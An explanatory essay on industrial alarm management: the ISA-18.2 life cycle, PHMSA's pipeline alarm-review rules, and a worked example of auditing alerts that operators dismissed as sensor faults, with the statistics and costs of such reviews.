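Companies can find weak alarms before an incident by regularly checking their alarm records. The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, describe alarm management as a life cycle. A company writes down its principles for alarms, identifies possible alarms, decides which to keep (a step called rationalisation), and designs and installs them. It then operates and maintains the alarms, monitors how they perform, controls any changes and audits the system. Staff use the results to revisit earlier stages, so a review can lead them to redesign or delete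 an alarm.

At the rationalisation stage, a team of operators and engineers justifies each alarm. For a pump's 79 °C bearing alarm, the record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What could cause it? | Lack of oil, a worn bearing or a faulty probe |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The bearing seizes and may start a fire |
| What should the operator do? | Slow the pump, check the vibration and send someone to look |
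| How long does the operator have? | 30 minutes |

If the team cannot name a response, the message belongs in a log. Reviewers can also use the record to compare what an operator did with what the team had agreed. For this alarm, an operator who wrote "faulty probe" without checking the vibration would have skipped an agreed step.

US pipeline companies are legally required to do some of this work. The federal rule for liquid pipelines, reproduced by eCFR, requires a written alarm management plan. Each month, the company must identify safety-related points that have had false or inhibited alarms, that the control system has stopped reading, or that have displayed a manually entered value for longer than maintenance required. At least once a year, it must verify alarm limits and descriptions and review whether the plan is effective. It must also address any deficiencies it finds.

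PHMSA's nonbinding guidance, *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), treats any alarm that could mislead a controller as false, including one that technicians cause during a test without telling the controller. PHMSA expects the company to record the date each deficiency was found, the remedy and the completion date. It also expects the company to look for root causes and trends across deficiencies, which could reveal, for example, that one model of transmitter causes most of the trouble.

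The monthly list has a serious weakness because someone must first decide which alarms were false. If nobody had found the oil at Marshall that month, a review that accepted the Enbridge analyst's judgement would have recorded real leak alarms as false. Engineers might then have made the leak detector less sensitive.

Companies can also shrink the list of events to review by defining their terms narrowly. Alday (2015), in the consultant's newsletter *Control Room Management Educational Program*, asks companies whether their definitions of "safety-related" and "alarm" help controllers to respond or merely shorten that list. PHMSA's definition of "safety-related" includes anything that could help someone recognise a developing problem, and its examples include leak detection and communications status. The communication-loss alarms that misled the controllers at Huntington Beach would therefore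 probably have belonged in a monthly review.

The rule followed a study in which the NTSB surveyed the industry, visited 12 pipeline companies and named alarm management as one of five areas for improvement. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), the regulator first proposed weekly reviews that would also look for events that should have set off an alarm but did not. Companies objected that they would have to hire staff for the reviews, and PHMSA settled on a monthly check with a narrower scope.

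PHMSA also dropped a requirement to review near misses, reasoning that they matter less for safety than reportable accidents. That left a gap in the review of alerts, because a true alert that an operator wrongly dismisses without serious consequences is a near miss. PHMSA later partly filled this gap with guidance interpreting the training rules to require companies to teach controllers the lessons of near misses as well as accidents.

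### Auditing alerts that operators dismissed

To audit dismissals, a reviewer samples alerts that operators closed as "sensor fault" and checks whether anyone ever found a fault in the sensor. The reviewer should not have worked on those shifts, for the same reason that a second person who hasn't already formed a view of a live alert should look at it.

In an invented example, operators at a plant closed 600 alerts as "sensor fault" in a year. A reviewer draws 60 of them at random and checks them against the maintenance records.

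| What the records contain | Sample of 60 | Estimate for all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| A technician found a fault | 33 | 330 |
| A technician tested the instrument and found no fault | 6 | 60 |
| Nobody tested the instrument | 21 | 210 |

The six alerts from healthy instruments need attention first. The reviewer compares each with other readings from the same hours and finds that two came from a real problem, such as a blocked cooling line that staff cleared the next day for another reason. Petro Rabigh's June shutdown would belong with these six if Schneider's account is correct.

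Two wrong dismissals in 60 would mean about 20 a year across the plant. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 70 (95% confidence interval). There may be more among the 21 untested instruments. Even if the reviewer had found none, the rate could still be as high as 5%, or 30 a year. The plant should therefore check every dismissed alert that could have meant serious harm and sample the rest.

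Operators should hear the results of the review, since feedback helped the students who had a good aid in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. The most useful message would be specific, such as "You closed this alert as a sensor fault on 4 March. The sensor was working, and the cooling line was blocked."

Maintenance staff can use the results to decide which instruments to repair. If four transmitters caused 20 of the 33 confirmed faults, replacing them would prevent about 200 false alerts a year, a third of the total, without making the alarms less sensitive.

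Engineers can also adjust the detector, but they should count only alerts that someone has confirmed as false. Otherwise, they could raise the pump bearing's alarm limit in response to an alarm that correctly detected a failing bearing. Raising that limit from 79 °C to 82 °C would remove nearly all the false alarms, but a failing bearing would then stay below the limit on half of its readings instead of 16%. If the false alarms come from a drifting probe, replacing the probe is better than raising the limit.

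Alerts are easier to audit if operators cannot close them on a guess. In computer security for electricity networks, Nozomi Networks' *NERC CIP-015 in Practice #7* recommends closing an alert without further action only when a record of planned work explains it in enough detail. If the record is missing or vague, it recommends that the company also improve its record-keeping. Nozomi sells network monitoring, and its recommendations are advice rather than measured results. A plant could apply the same idea by labelling an alert "suspected sensor fault" until a technician has recorded what was wrong with the instrument.

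Reviewers should judge a dismissal by the evidence the operator had, because outcomes depend partly on luck. Most of the 21 untested alerts in the example were probably false, so most of the dismissals were probably correct. But the operators had no test to support their decisions, and dismissing alerts without testing them would eventually lead them to dismiss a true one.

Using the audit to rank or punish operators would make it less reliable, because an operator who expects blame can keep an alert out of the sample by choosing a vaguer label, such as "monitoring". Chemical Processing similarly says that operators explain their thinking more readily in an investigation when its aim is to improve the system.

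### What reviews cost and what they achieve

The audit in the example would be cheap. If the reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 60 alerts and another four hours on each of the six from healthy instruments, the audit would take 54 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that is $5,400. Testing more instruments would cost extra, but staff should be testing them anyway before they trust their readings again.

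Monthly reviews cost more than less frequent ones. PHMSA reported that, during the consultation on the pipeline rule, one company estimated that weekly reviews of its control system would cost $52,000 a year, or $1,000 each. At that price, monthly reviews would cost $12,000 a year. The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because trade associations submitted it while arguing against the proposal. PHMSA forecast that the benefits of the whole rule, which also covers fatigue and training, would exceed its costs by about $6 million over ten years.

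For a company that faces a loss like the $160 million from the Huntington Beach spill, spending $12,000 a year on reviews would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such an accident by 1 in 13,000. A careful review seems likely to achieve that small reduction at a company with alarms like Beta's. A company with reliable alarms and few dismissals would gain less.

The evidence on what reviews achieve is much weaker than the argument based on cost. Rationalised alarms reduced errors in the simulated formaldehyde plant, but most of the participants were students. Amplify reports a fall in communication-loss alarms, but this is a company's account of a single site, and the fall followed new equipment, not a review.

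A falling number of alarms is also a poor measure of success. A low average can hide a dangerous day, as at Toledo, and a plant can reduce its count by inhibiting alarms it needs.

The number of wrong dismissals would be a better measure, but one plant has too few of them to detect a change. In the audit example, reviewers would need to check about 1,400 closed alerts before a new programme and another 1,400 afterwards to have a good chance of detecting a halving in the rate of wrong dismissals, and the plant closes only 600 a year. Several plants could pool their audits, or one plant could track the share of dismissed alerts that nobody tested. If that share fell from 35% to 15%, a sample of about 70 alerts before the programme and another 70 afterwards would usually be enough to detect the change.
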